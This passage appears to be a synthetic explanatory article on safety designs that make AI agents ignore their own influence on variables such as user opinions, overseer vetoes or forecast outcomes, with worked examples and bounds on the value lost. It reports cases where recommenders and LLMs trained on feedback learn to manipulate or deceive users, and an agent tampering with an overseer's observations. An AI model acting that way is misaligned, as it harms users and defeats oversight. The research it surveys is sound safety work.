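# How much real value is lost when agents are made to ignore their own influence

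## Ignoring one's own influence, and how the loss is counted

An artificial agent that picks actions to maximize a measure of success ordinarily accounts for everything its actions change. In a family of AI safety proposals, designers single out a part of the world, called the ignored variable, and build the agent to choose as if its action had no effect on it. The ignored variable might be a user's opinions, a shutdown button or the event a forecast is about. The action still affects this variable, but the agent leaves that effect out when it ranks its options, so the ranking can be wrong by any measure that counts every consequence. The resulting loss of value can be zero, small or unbounded, depending on the case.

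A news feed shows why designers would accept such a loss. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a system that selects posts to get as many clicks from a user as possible. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. But posts also change what the user thinks, and the clicks of a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system can raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. To fix this with a better measure of success, someone would have to write down which opinions users ought to hold, a task that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider unenviable and possibly unethical. They add cases where the objection is legal or institutional. A trading system that moves a market price on purpose may be committing market manipulation, however much it earns. A judge may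 have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences of the ruling, because others are responsible for weighing them.

### Removing the incentive, forbidding the effect, penalizing it

Designers could forbid the feed to change users' opinions, but nearly every post changes some opinion a little, so the feed would have almost nothing left to show. A milder option is to subtract from the click count a penalty that grows as the user's opinions move away from a reference point. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that this penalty ties the feed's score directly to the user's opinions, which gives the feed a reason to control them by keeping them near the reference point. If the user takes up a new interest, or drifts toward extremism because of what other people publish, the feed improves its score by counteracting the change.

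When the incentive is removed, the feed still earns its score from clicks, but changes in opinion no longer raise or lower that score. Opinions can still change through outside causes or as a side effect, meaning an influence that the agent causes without aiming at it. Carey recommends removal where the worry is deliberate manipulation and some drift is acceptable, and a penalty where the designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to hold it there. Side effects can still be serious. Some users prefer to click on persuasive videos, and a feed that shows those videos for that reason may change minds as thoroughly as one designed to change them. Removal is therefore safe only if the ignored variable withstands unintended influence, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

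### Causal influence diagrams and the test for an incentive

Expected utility is the standard yardstick for choices of this kind. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

E[U | a] = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

A causal influence diagram adds a picture of how the action brings about the outcome. It has nodes and arrows but no loops, and most arrows stand for direct causal influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the types of node with a system that recommends a calorie intake. The recommendation is a decision node and the user's fitness is a utility node. The user's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker are chance nodes, which follow probabilities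 from the model of the world and are not chosen by the agent. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses, here the step count. In the diagram for the news feed, arrows run from the posts to the clicks, from the posts to the user's opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks.

Researchers use the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causality to separate the effects of a decision along different causal routes. The expression do(X = x) stands for an intervention that replaces the mechanism that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. If online lectures empty the hall, seeing a full hall is evidence that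 the lecture is not online, but if someone fills the hall by intervention, a full hall is no evidence either way. The operator can also express mixed hypotheticals, such as what the test results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Comparing those results with the ordinary offline results isolates the part of the decision's effect that comes through attendance.

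Everitt and colleagues build their definition of an instrumental control incentive on this kind of hypothetical. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In the feed example, X is the user's opinions. Suppose the user sees the posts that the optimal policy selects but holds the opinions that other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the agent gets its clicks partly by influencing opinions. The definition excludes side effects, so an optimal policy may change X substantially and consistently without there being an incentive to influence X, if X doesn't affect utility.

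The diagram alone determines whether the inequality can hold, but whether it does in a particular case also depends on the numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X is the same under d as under the actual decision. If no path leads from X to a utility node, X may differ but utility does not. For any diagram with the required path, Carey constructs an example in which the inequality holds. The decision is 0 or 1, each node along the path copies the one before it, and everything else stays at 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces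 utility to 0.

In the feed's diagram, the user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but their original opinions do not, because no post can change what the user thought beforehand. To remove the incentive, a designer has to break the path. *Agent Incentives* proposes doing this by replacing actual clicks in the reward with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences.

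The test does not measure the strength of an incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so a diagram does not show how much utility an agent loses when designers cut the path. The test also does not distinguish honest influence from manipulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a human overseer who watches an agent's conduct and then decides whether to veto its plans. The agent can influence that decision by earning the overseer's trust through good behavior or by tampering with what the overseer sees. Both methods work through the overseer's observations and satisfy the criterion, so a design that cuts every path through those observations removes honest influence as well as manipulation.

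The result can also depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Carey, crediting Paul Christiano, gives the example of a program that learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. The program has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of its environment if it is drawn as an agent that seeks reward, but not if it is drawn as a function that seeks the highest estimate. In the second diagram, its influence on the next state is a side effect, though the program is physically the same and may do the same harm.

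### Where the baseline comes from

An agent that ignores its effect on a variable must still assume a value or distribution for that variable, called the baseline. The designs that follow take the baseline from a fixed reference, from a rare event in which the agent's influence is physically absent, or from the agent's own policy.

A fixed reference does not depend on the action under evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues offer increasingly ambitious versions: the agent can hold the variable at its present value, apply a rule for how it tends to change, or forecast it under a default policy that the designers trust. The reference can also be a distribution instead of a single value. *Human Control* (2023) compares two treatments of a shutdown instruction. Utility indifference fixes the instruction at one value, while causal indifference spreads probability over both possibilities, so that the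 agent also prepares for the one it might otherwise neglect. Both remove the causal link from the agent's earlier action to the instruction. In all these versions, the incentive returns if the reference depends even indirectly on the agent's action.

Some systems acquire a fixed reference for reasons unrelated to safety. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, observe that in ordinary supervised learning the correct answers in the training data don't depend on what the system predicts. After deployment, the system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on events, whether or not they do.

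*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, in which a rare event supplies the baseline. With a small probability, the answer is erased before anyone reads it, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle receives no score. If F is the quantity in question and E is the erasure, the best answer under a suitable scoring rule is E[F | E], the average of F given that nobody reads the answer. The designers can measure a world without the oracle's influence because it occasionally occurs, so they do not have to model it. However, they get less data, since only the erased answers provide feedback. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasure happens only inside the agent's planning model, which in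 effect turns the rare event back into a fixed reference.

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, takes the baseline from the agent's own behavior, following an idea of Chris Olah's. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ any alternative. The score of π′ is the expected utility when the ignored variable behaves as it does under π and everything else responds to π′. The rule accepts π only if no alternative scores higher than π. Such a policy is a fixed point because it is the best choice given the state of the world that it produces. Taylor shows that one always exists if the agent may randomize. The simpler method in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* treats the ignored variable as independent of the action, so someone has to supply a distribution for it.

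A commenter on Taylor's post gives a small example of a fixed point. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the utility is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match. Neither definite output is a fixed point. If the agent outputs 0, it must take the opponent's 0 as given, which makes 1 the better output, and the same reasoning rules out 1. A fair coin toss is a fixed point because the opponent's digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both outputs look equally good to the agent. The agent calculates an expected utility of 0.5 for the toss but actually gets 0, since the opponent always copies. Predictors that engineers keep retraining on data changed by the predictions themselves can also settle at a fixed point, which is called performative stability.

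### True, modified and intended value

The two figures in the copying game, 0 and 0.5, measure different quantities. True value is expected utility under the stated utility function, counting every effect of the action, including effects through the ignored variable. Modified value is the expected utility that the agent maximizes after the baseline replaces the agent's effect on the ignored variable. The loss is the best attainable true value minus the true value of what the agent does. All three omit anything that the stated utility function leaves out, whereas intended value, which is what the designers or the people affected want, includes it.

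Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way takes more time, so the reward is only 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push the person into the river. The stated reward has no term for the push. The ignored variable is the person's position, which the baseline holds at "on the path", so the short way is blocked there. An ideal reward function would subtract 11 for the push, but the designers are assumed not to have one.

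| Plan | True value | Modified value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the person, take the short way | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes true value pushes, while one that maximizes modified value walks round, which lowers true value by 9 and raises intended value by 2. The loss is real by the stated measure, but the agent could only gain those 9 points by pushing, and the measure left out what the push did to the person. In general, a fall in true value can be a gain in intended value whenever steering a variable benefits the agent by harming something missing from the utility function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result for agents with a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the real goal, a sufficiently capable agent that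 maximizes it brings about catastrophe, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the present state of affairs. The theorem concerns limits on capability in general, so it does not show that ignoring one particular variable is the limit that helps.

Intended value is the hardest of the three to pin down, especially when the ignored variable is what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, partly because of the AI system itself. Each definition either leads to influence that the person would not welcome or makes the system too averse to risk. The difficulty remains even when preferences are constant. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds them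 reliable, stops checking, and after a year can no longer reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals have not changed, but if the stated utility is approval of each answer, the growing dependence may count as a success. Oberman measures the harm against what the person could have attained without the assistant, and proves that removing the incentive to cultivate reliance does not restore value that the advice has already diverted.

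### A bound on the loss

For true value, at least, a simple inequality limits the damage. Write the true value of an action a as

V(a) = D(a) + M(a)

where D(a) is the modified value and M(a) is the remainder, everything that the baseline leaves out. Let b be the action with the highest true value and c the action that the agent chooses because it has the highest modified value. The loss is

V(b) − V(c) = [D(b) − D(c)] + [M(b) − M(c)]

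The first bracket is never positive, because no action has a higher D than c. Hence

loss ≤ M(b) − M(c) ≤ largest M − smallest M

The letters can stand for whole policies or single actions. If the baseline comes from the agent's own policy, D and M are evaluated at the fixed point the agent has reached. An agent that maximizes D only to within some error e can lose at most e more.

In the ice-cream example, M is 10 for the push, because all of its value comes from the person's changed position, and 0 for the long way. The bound is 10 and the loss is 9. The loss is 1 less than the bound because the long way has a modified value of 1 and the push has a modified value of 0.

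The two parts of the bound M(b) − M(c) call for different judgments. A high M(b) is gain from steering that the agent forgoes. Designers who chose to have the agent ignore the variable will often be glad to lose that gain, although it may include benefits of honest influence, such as trust that an overseer would have been right to give. A negative M(c) is harm that the agent does through the ignored variable and fails to count. The designers cared enough about this harm to include it in the stated utility function, but the modification removes it from the agent's calculation.

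The agent loses value only if M varies between actions. In the copying game, M is −0.5 for every policy at the fixed point, so the agent overrates every policy by the same amount, still ranks them correctly, and loses nothing. Even when M varies widely, the loss is zero if the action with the highest modified value also has the highest true value.

No general argument can improve on the bound, as a choice between two actions shows. Doing nothing has D = 0 and M = 0, while the alternative has D = 1 and M = −1000. In the feed example, the alternative could be a post that would earn one extra click from the user as they are now, but would change their views so much that they leave the site and a thousand later clicks are lost. The agent compares 1 with 0 and shows the post. The post's true value is −999, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the loss is 999 and the bound is 1000. As the post's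 advantage in modified value shrinks from 1 toward 0, the loss approaches 1000. The figure of 1000 is arbitrary. With M = −K the loss is K − 1, so the loss has no limit if K has none.

A ceiling on the loss therefore has to come from facts about the ignored variable, such as how far the agent can move it. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The average of any quantity differs between the two distributions by at most the total variation times the quantity's range. Oberman uses this inequality to compare a person's prospects with and without an adviser. Suppose that no action shifts the distribution of the ignored variable by more than κ in total variation from the baseline, that utility has a range of R, and that no hidden common cause links the variable to utility. Then M lies between −κR and κR, and the loss is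 at most 2κR. With κ = 0.05 and a range of 100 clicks, the loss is at most 10 clicks.

The guarantee weakens when effects accumulate over time. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, which makes each step count γ times as much as the one before, Oberman gives a limit of κ/(1 − γ)² on the difference in value between two processes whose steps differ by at most κ. At γ = 0.99, a shift of one percentage point per step (κ = 0.01) already raises this limit to 100. The total reward cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the limit adds no information.

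## Path-specific objectives: the blocked path and the article recommender

Path-specific objectives are a way to train agents that act many times in the same environment, such as a feed that selects new posts every day. Influencing users' opinions early can increase the agent's reward at every later step, so the agent has more to gain from influencing them than it would in a single choice. Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the environment into a delicate part, Z, which the agent should not use as a means to an end, and a robust part, S, which it may influence freely. For a feed, Z could be the users' opinions and S the number of people who visit the site.

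A variable is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Users' opinions are subtle because designers may have no acceptable ranking of them. The memory that holds the agent's reward function is subtle because designers cannot enforce a penalty for tampering with it, even though they know exactly what it should contain. An agent that rewrites the memory can also delete the penalty.

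### How the agent scores an action

The designers first choose a default action ā, for example a random selection of posts. They also need a policy π for the steps that follow, normally the one the agent expects to use. A model of the environment then works out which values Z would take, now and later, if the agent took ā. Call these values Z_ā. The agent scores each available action a by letting everything else respond to a while Z follows its default course:

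score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z_ā)]

An ordinary agent would use Z_a, the opinions that the action itself produces. The method takes its name from Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure how much a cause changes an outcome along selected causal paths. The effect of a is the score above minus the expected utility of ā, but the subtracted term is the same for every action, so it does not change the ranking.

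The method deletes the arrows in the causal influence diagram from each action and each robust state to the next delicate state, Z. If the arrows from the robust states remained, the recommender could still gain by changing opinions indirectly, such as by attracting new visitors whose comments persuade the others. The arrows from Z to the reward remain, so the recommender still uses people's opinions to predict clicks. No directed path now leads from the action to Z, so by the criterion in *Agent Incentives* the recommender no longer has an instrumental control incentive over Z.

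The three kinds of fixed reference described earlier suit different situations.

| Baseline | Value given to Z at a later step | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A forecast of Z under a default policy that the designers trust | They can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | A forecast from a rule for how Z changes | They know how Z tends to develop |
| Fixed state | The value of Z at the time of the decision, or at the start | They can record Z and expect little change |

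Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. They also want the baseline to be independent of the policy being trained, because otherwise the usual convergence proofs for learning algorithms would not apply. Taylor's rule and decoupled approval (a training method in which the approval concerns a different action from the one taken) do not meet this condition, because both use the agent's own policy.

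Outside a simulator, designers usually cannot measure these scores by experiment. Suppose today's posts bring new visitors who affect both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. To score the posts, the designers need tomorrow's clicks with the visitors present and the opinions users would hold if the visitors had never come. No trial can supply both, because in any one trial the visitors either came or did not. Farquhar and colleagues, using a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, conclude that experiments can identify the effect only over a single time step. In a simulator, designers can make the extra assumptions the calculation needs, but elsewhere they have to approximate. Even a poor approximation removes the incentive, but it may give actions the wrong scores.

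### The blocked path

The robot and the ice-cream cone are the simplest example of the method. The robot chooses one step at a time. Taking the long way gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Taking the short way gives a reward of 10 and also ends the episode, but trying it while the person is standing there does nothing. Pushing the person gives no reward by itself, and the corrected reward subtracts 11 for it.

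The path-specific robot takes the long way, as before, but it updates its baseline at every decision. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot includes that in its next baseline and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person by mistake.

| Agent | Stated reward | Reward with harm charged |
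|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

They give the last row without a derivation, but a short calculation comes close to it. Suppose that a random step picks each of the two unintended actions with a probability of 5%. With the person in the river, the robot aims for the short way and its expected reward v satisfies

v = 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × v

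which gives v ≈ 9.53. With the person on the path, the robot aims for the long way and its expected reward w satisfies

w = 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × w + 0.05 × 9.53

which gives w ≈ 1.45. The robot pushes the person in about 5.3% of episodes. At 11 per push this costs 0.58 on average and leaves 0.87. On the same assumptions, a robot that kept to the long way even after an accidental push would end up with only about 0.45, so it helps that the robot adapts to the new situation.

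The example also has a weak point, because the robot's calculation counts only the wasted step against the push. If delay carries no penalty, pushing and then taking the long way has a modified value of 1, the same as taking the long way alone. If pushing also earns a reward of 0.1, say because the person is standing on a coin, the plan with the push scores 1.1. The robot then pushes the person for the 0.1, finds the short way open at its next decision and takes it. It earns 10.1 by the stated reward and −0.9 once the harm is subtracted, almost the same result as the ordinary agent, although it never aimed to clear the path.

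### The article recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news service. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built it for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) to study recommenders that change their own audience. The service has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulator draws some users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a neural network picks an article for each. The user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type of article, and the network gets a reward of 1 for each click. Each click makes that type of user more loyal. By assumption, users also become more interested in whatever the network shows them.

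A population of networks learns over 2,000 steps. After every step, each network adjusts to predict the next clicks better, which gives it little incentive to influence its users. A second layer of learning, called population-based training, adds that incentive. Every ten steps, it replaces the worst networks with copies of the best, so a network is more likely to be copied if its earlier choices have made its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues had found that this layer made users' interests change faster and further, although only networks with an accuracy above 60% caused more change than networks trained without it.

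The path-specific versions calculate the score that determines which networks survive using a baseline in place of the users' actual interests. The fixed state uses the users' initial interests. The policy baseline uses the interests that users would have developed under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumes that each user's interest in their favorite type of article grows slightly at every step.

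Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Farquhar and colleagues had classed users' loyalty as robust, and it changed as much as before, as they intended.

The agents lost very little by the stated measure. This may be partly because the networks still received much of the benefit of narrower tastes without aiming for it. Interests drifted even when the recommendations were random, and they drifted faster when a network kept showing the same topic, which an accurate network tends to do. It is harder to say how much the users gained, because Farquhar and colleagues did not know which interests the users ought to have and so could not calculate a corrected reward as they had for the robot.

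### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy for the same service, called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and swap copies after every step. If a learner makes its users predictable, the next learner gets the benefit. When there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner gets the same users twice before a selection.

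The first test of the idea was a game in which an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round than cooperating, but having cooperated in the previous round is worth 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want the agent to consider only the current round, which means it should defect. Counted over all rounds, the agent loses 0.5 per round compared with always cooperating, so the total loss grows without limit as the game goes on.

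Simple learning algorithms defected, as intended. When population-based training was added, agents often learned to cooperate because selection rewarded them for the effects of their earlier moves. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level. However, small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in the news service, however. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The learners return to the same environments after a full rotation, so swapping only weakens the incentive. The copies also diverge after the start, whereas a proper baseline would begin from the situation in which the agent is choosing. In their own runs, the constant changes slowed learning and at first reduced the drift in interests. Later the variety made the networks more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

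### Stability: are unintended side effects harmless?

The coin on the path and the drifting readers are both failures of stability, the condition that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also mention programs that make users type a confirmation before deleting their work, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion.

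Stability is hard to prove, though a single harmful accident can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as an empirical matter of degree. They suggest it may hold for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for political opinions, which already withstand pressure from many sides.

Evidence on the second suggestion is mixed. According to the literature review in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), some field experiments on recommenders found no short-term effect on political attitudes, while work on music services found that recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. Simulations show stronger effects over long periods, but the results depend on the modelers' assumptions about users, as in the news service above.

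Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came close to testing side effects directly with an experiment on chatbots. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Some discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending a decision or advocating any value. The others read a fixed text of considerations written by the same models. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to almost zero.

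These chatbots influenced people's values without being asked to. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, so the effects would not cancel out across users. But the influence from one conversation faded within a single task, which is mildly encouraging for stability, though we can't infer the effects of years of daily use from a ten-minute chat.

Deliberate influence seems to last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots steered people toward stricter or more lenient moral judgments, and that the changes persisted for 14 days. The two experiments measured different things, so their results are not strictly comparable, but together they fit the profile of a puzzle box, in which values recover from accidental pressure but give way to skilled pressure.

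There is also evidence that training can produce skilled manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Removing the incentive to manipulate would lower the average rating very little here. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the other 98% of users cannot be swayed, a model that gives up manipulation but still does its best for everyone else loses at most 0.02 in average rating. The ratings do not measure the harm that the targeted users would avoid.

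### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more specific concern that an agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still influence it systematically if the variable shares information with something else that affects the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues connect this concern with stability.

One example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to maximize their spending. If a beginner loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon, the beginner may conclude that the weapon decided the fight and buy it. To prevent this, the designers make the player's ranking of the weapons the ignored variable, so the system predicts purchases as if the match had not changed that ranking.

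This works if the choice is between a cheap sword and an equally good but flashier and more expensive one. A beginner who loses to either sword learns that swords are useful, but only the flashy one distorts their ranking of the two. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the beginner will buy the cheap sword either way, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

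If the flashy sword is replaced with a mace, a beginner who loses to it starts to rank maces higher and also begins to learn how to fight with one. These two changes always occur together in the system's data, so the data contains no player who has learned about maces but ranks them as before. To score the match, the system has to predict what such a player would buy. If its model attributes past purchases to the ranking, the method works as intended. If its model attributes them to the new knowledge, which fits the data just as well, the system predicts a mace sale and promotes maces exactly as it would have without the safeguard.

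More data may not solve the problem, because the rare players who combine the new knowledge with the old ranking may be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how well the weapons perform and buys the mace for its looks. A system that learned from such players would use their unusual tastes to choose everyone's opponents.

Krueger and colleagues found a learning program making a similar mistake. In the game against one's own previous move, they used Q-learning to train an agent to maximize only the current round's reward, with no second layer of learning that could reward it for later effects. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before too, and that earlier cooperation raised its reward. It credited the reward to its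 current move, and so behaved as if it were giving up reward now to get more later.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of both *Agent Incentives* and the path-specific method, accepted that a variable is not safe from influence just because the agent has no incentive to control it. He replied that the criterion identifies the agent's instrumental goals, the things it would control in order to increase its utility. He and his colleagues had added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name to distinguish this from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt allowed that there might be subtleties. His defense holds for the theorem, which assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. It is less reassuring for someone who has to train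 the model on data in which the ranking and the knowledge always vary together.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman defended the method on more practical grounds. He argued that it makes an agent put less effort into manipulation, though he did not expect it to prevent all changes of opinion. If every available post changes people's minds, the feed will change minds whichever posts it shows. He also gave an example that lets us calculate the loss.

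A feed arranges five posts in a row, and the user either follows the link to the next one or leaves. The user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. The first link to a panda post succeeds with probability only 0.4, but a user who follows it comes to like pandas and then follows every further panda link. Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 2. The modified feed calculates clicks as if the user's opinion of pandas never changed. This gives 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so the feed shows cats and loses 1.03 clicks. The loss grows without limit as the row gets longer, because cats never bring more than 1 click on average, while pandas bring 0.4 per post. The loss consists entirely of clicks the feed could have gained by changing the user's opinion, and includes no harm left out of its calculation.

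For the mace, Holtman suggested making the system ignore its effect on the player's knowledge too. Designers could do the same for every other variable that carries information about the ranking. Each addition makes the system worse at its stated task, and Holtman observed that in practice it would be simpler to pick opponents with a random number generator. Designers can therefore meet the objection, but the system's performance falls further as more variables are linked to the one they wanted to protect.

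Holtman also doubted that a real service could learn a user's original opinions. One user provides too few clicks, and a model built from many users' clicks blurs the difference between opinions before and after the feed influenced them. Showing each user a single post would avoid this but leave little data to learn from. Users may not even have settled original opinions for the baseline to record. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that people often form a preference when asked for it, and that their answers change with the wording. For example, more patients favor a treatment when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate.

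### Influence that people want

The feed in Holtman's example loses only clicks, but an agent acting as a tutor or therapist would be of little use if it never tried to change anyone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built two small games that show how much the loss depends on the task.

In the first game, an agent is strong with a probability of 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who cannot see its strength attacks if it retreats. The agent earns 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for the move that suits its strength, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Ordinary training produces an agent that bluffs by always defending, and it earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. A path-specific agent ignores its effect on the opponent, so it retreats when weak and earns 0.9 × 3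 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The agent therefore earns 0.1 less by being honest than by bluffing, while the opponent, who earns 1 for attacking a weak agent or sparing a strong one, earns 0.1 more.

In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a report to another player, who bets on what the number is. The agent earns a reward when the bet is right, although one time in ten it could earn more by misleading the player. The agent can earn a reward only by influencing the bet, so once training removes that influence, every report scores the same and the agent learns nothing.

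Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from and an exact definition of deception, and in these games the check covered every possible situation. Designers turn to path-specific objectives when they cannot define the bad influence precisely, and shielding cannot replace them in those cases.

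The worked cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* show similar trade-offs. The paper groups the path-specific method with objectives that evaluate each action by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. The table compares this kind of agent with an ordinary one, which evaluates each step by the person's preferences at that moment.

| Case | Ordinary agent | Agent that uses the preferences without AI |
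|---|---|---|
| Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if exposed | Exposes him | Leaves him alone |
| A tired client would welcome exercise after enough nudging | Nudges | Does nothing |
| Clickbait pleases readers now but destroys their trust | Shows news until the last step | Shows clickbait |
| Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life | Leaves him alone | Urges him to write |

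The first two cases have the same mathematical structure and differ only in the story, so an agent given only the numbers has to treat them alike. Yet most people would want the agent to leave Bob alone, while opinions on the personal trainer may differ.

In the other two cases, ignoring influence does harm even by the measure that the ordinary agent maximizes. The agent keeps showing clickbait because it chooses articles as if readers' trust were intact. It keeps urging Derek on because it acts on the ambition he would still have if it had left him alone, while the real Derek rates each further step as a poet at −10. His losses grow for as long as the agent continues, so they have no upper bound.

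An agent that updated its baseline at every decision, as the robot does, would notice Derek's unhappiness and stop. But it would also treat any damage already done as part of the new baseline. If Bob had come to believe in conspiracy theories, for whatever reason, the agent would take his new tastes as given and keep supplying them. Designers have to choose between a baseline that leaves out real changes in people and one that includes changes the agent may have caused.

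One alternative in the same paper permits influence only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to hold, they would prefer the result to having no AI. This rule protects Bob, Derek and the readers, but it also forbids the trainer to act, and in many settings it permits only inaction. Kanwal and Tran instead want designers to govern influence openly. They point out that schools and public health services shape preferences on purpose, and propose that AI systems do the same within limits, so that people's values remain coherent and people endorse the changes on reflection. Someone then has to decide which changes meet that standard, and Farquhar and colleagues proposed removing the incentive because they wanted to avoid such decisions.

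The method gives designers some flexibility because they choose which variables to protect. A tutoring system could class students' political opinions as delicate and their knowledge as robust, so that it still has an incentive to teach. This would probably work well for algebra. But a history or economics lesson can change what students know and what they favor at the same time, as losing to a mace did for the beginner in the game.

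## Counterfactual oracles: forecasts made as if nobody will read them

A tutor affects its students in many ways, so its designers must choose which effects it should ignore. An oracle only answers questions, so it affects the world when someone reads its answer. Designers can physically block that effect by hiding the answer. The ignored variable is then the readers' reaction, and the baseline is what happens when nobody reads the answer.

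A forecast can come true because readers trust it and act on it. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If investors believe the prediction, the company may soon go bankrupt, and the system receives a perfect score for accuracy. The counterfactual oracle, a design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, gains nothing from such a prediction.

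### How erasure works

In this design, a random device erases a small share of answers unread, say 1%, and an automatic system scores only those. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 when the erasure E happens and 0 otherwise,

reward = I_E × S(F, o)

S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the average of F. The usual choice is the squared error with a minus sign. It is proper because

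E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)²

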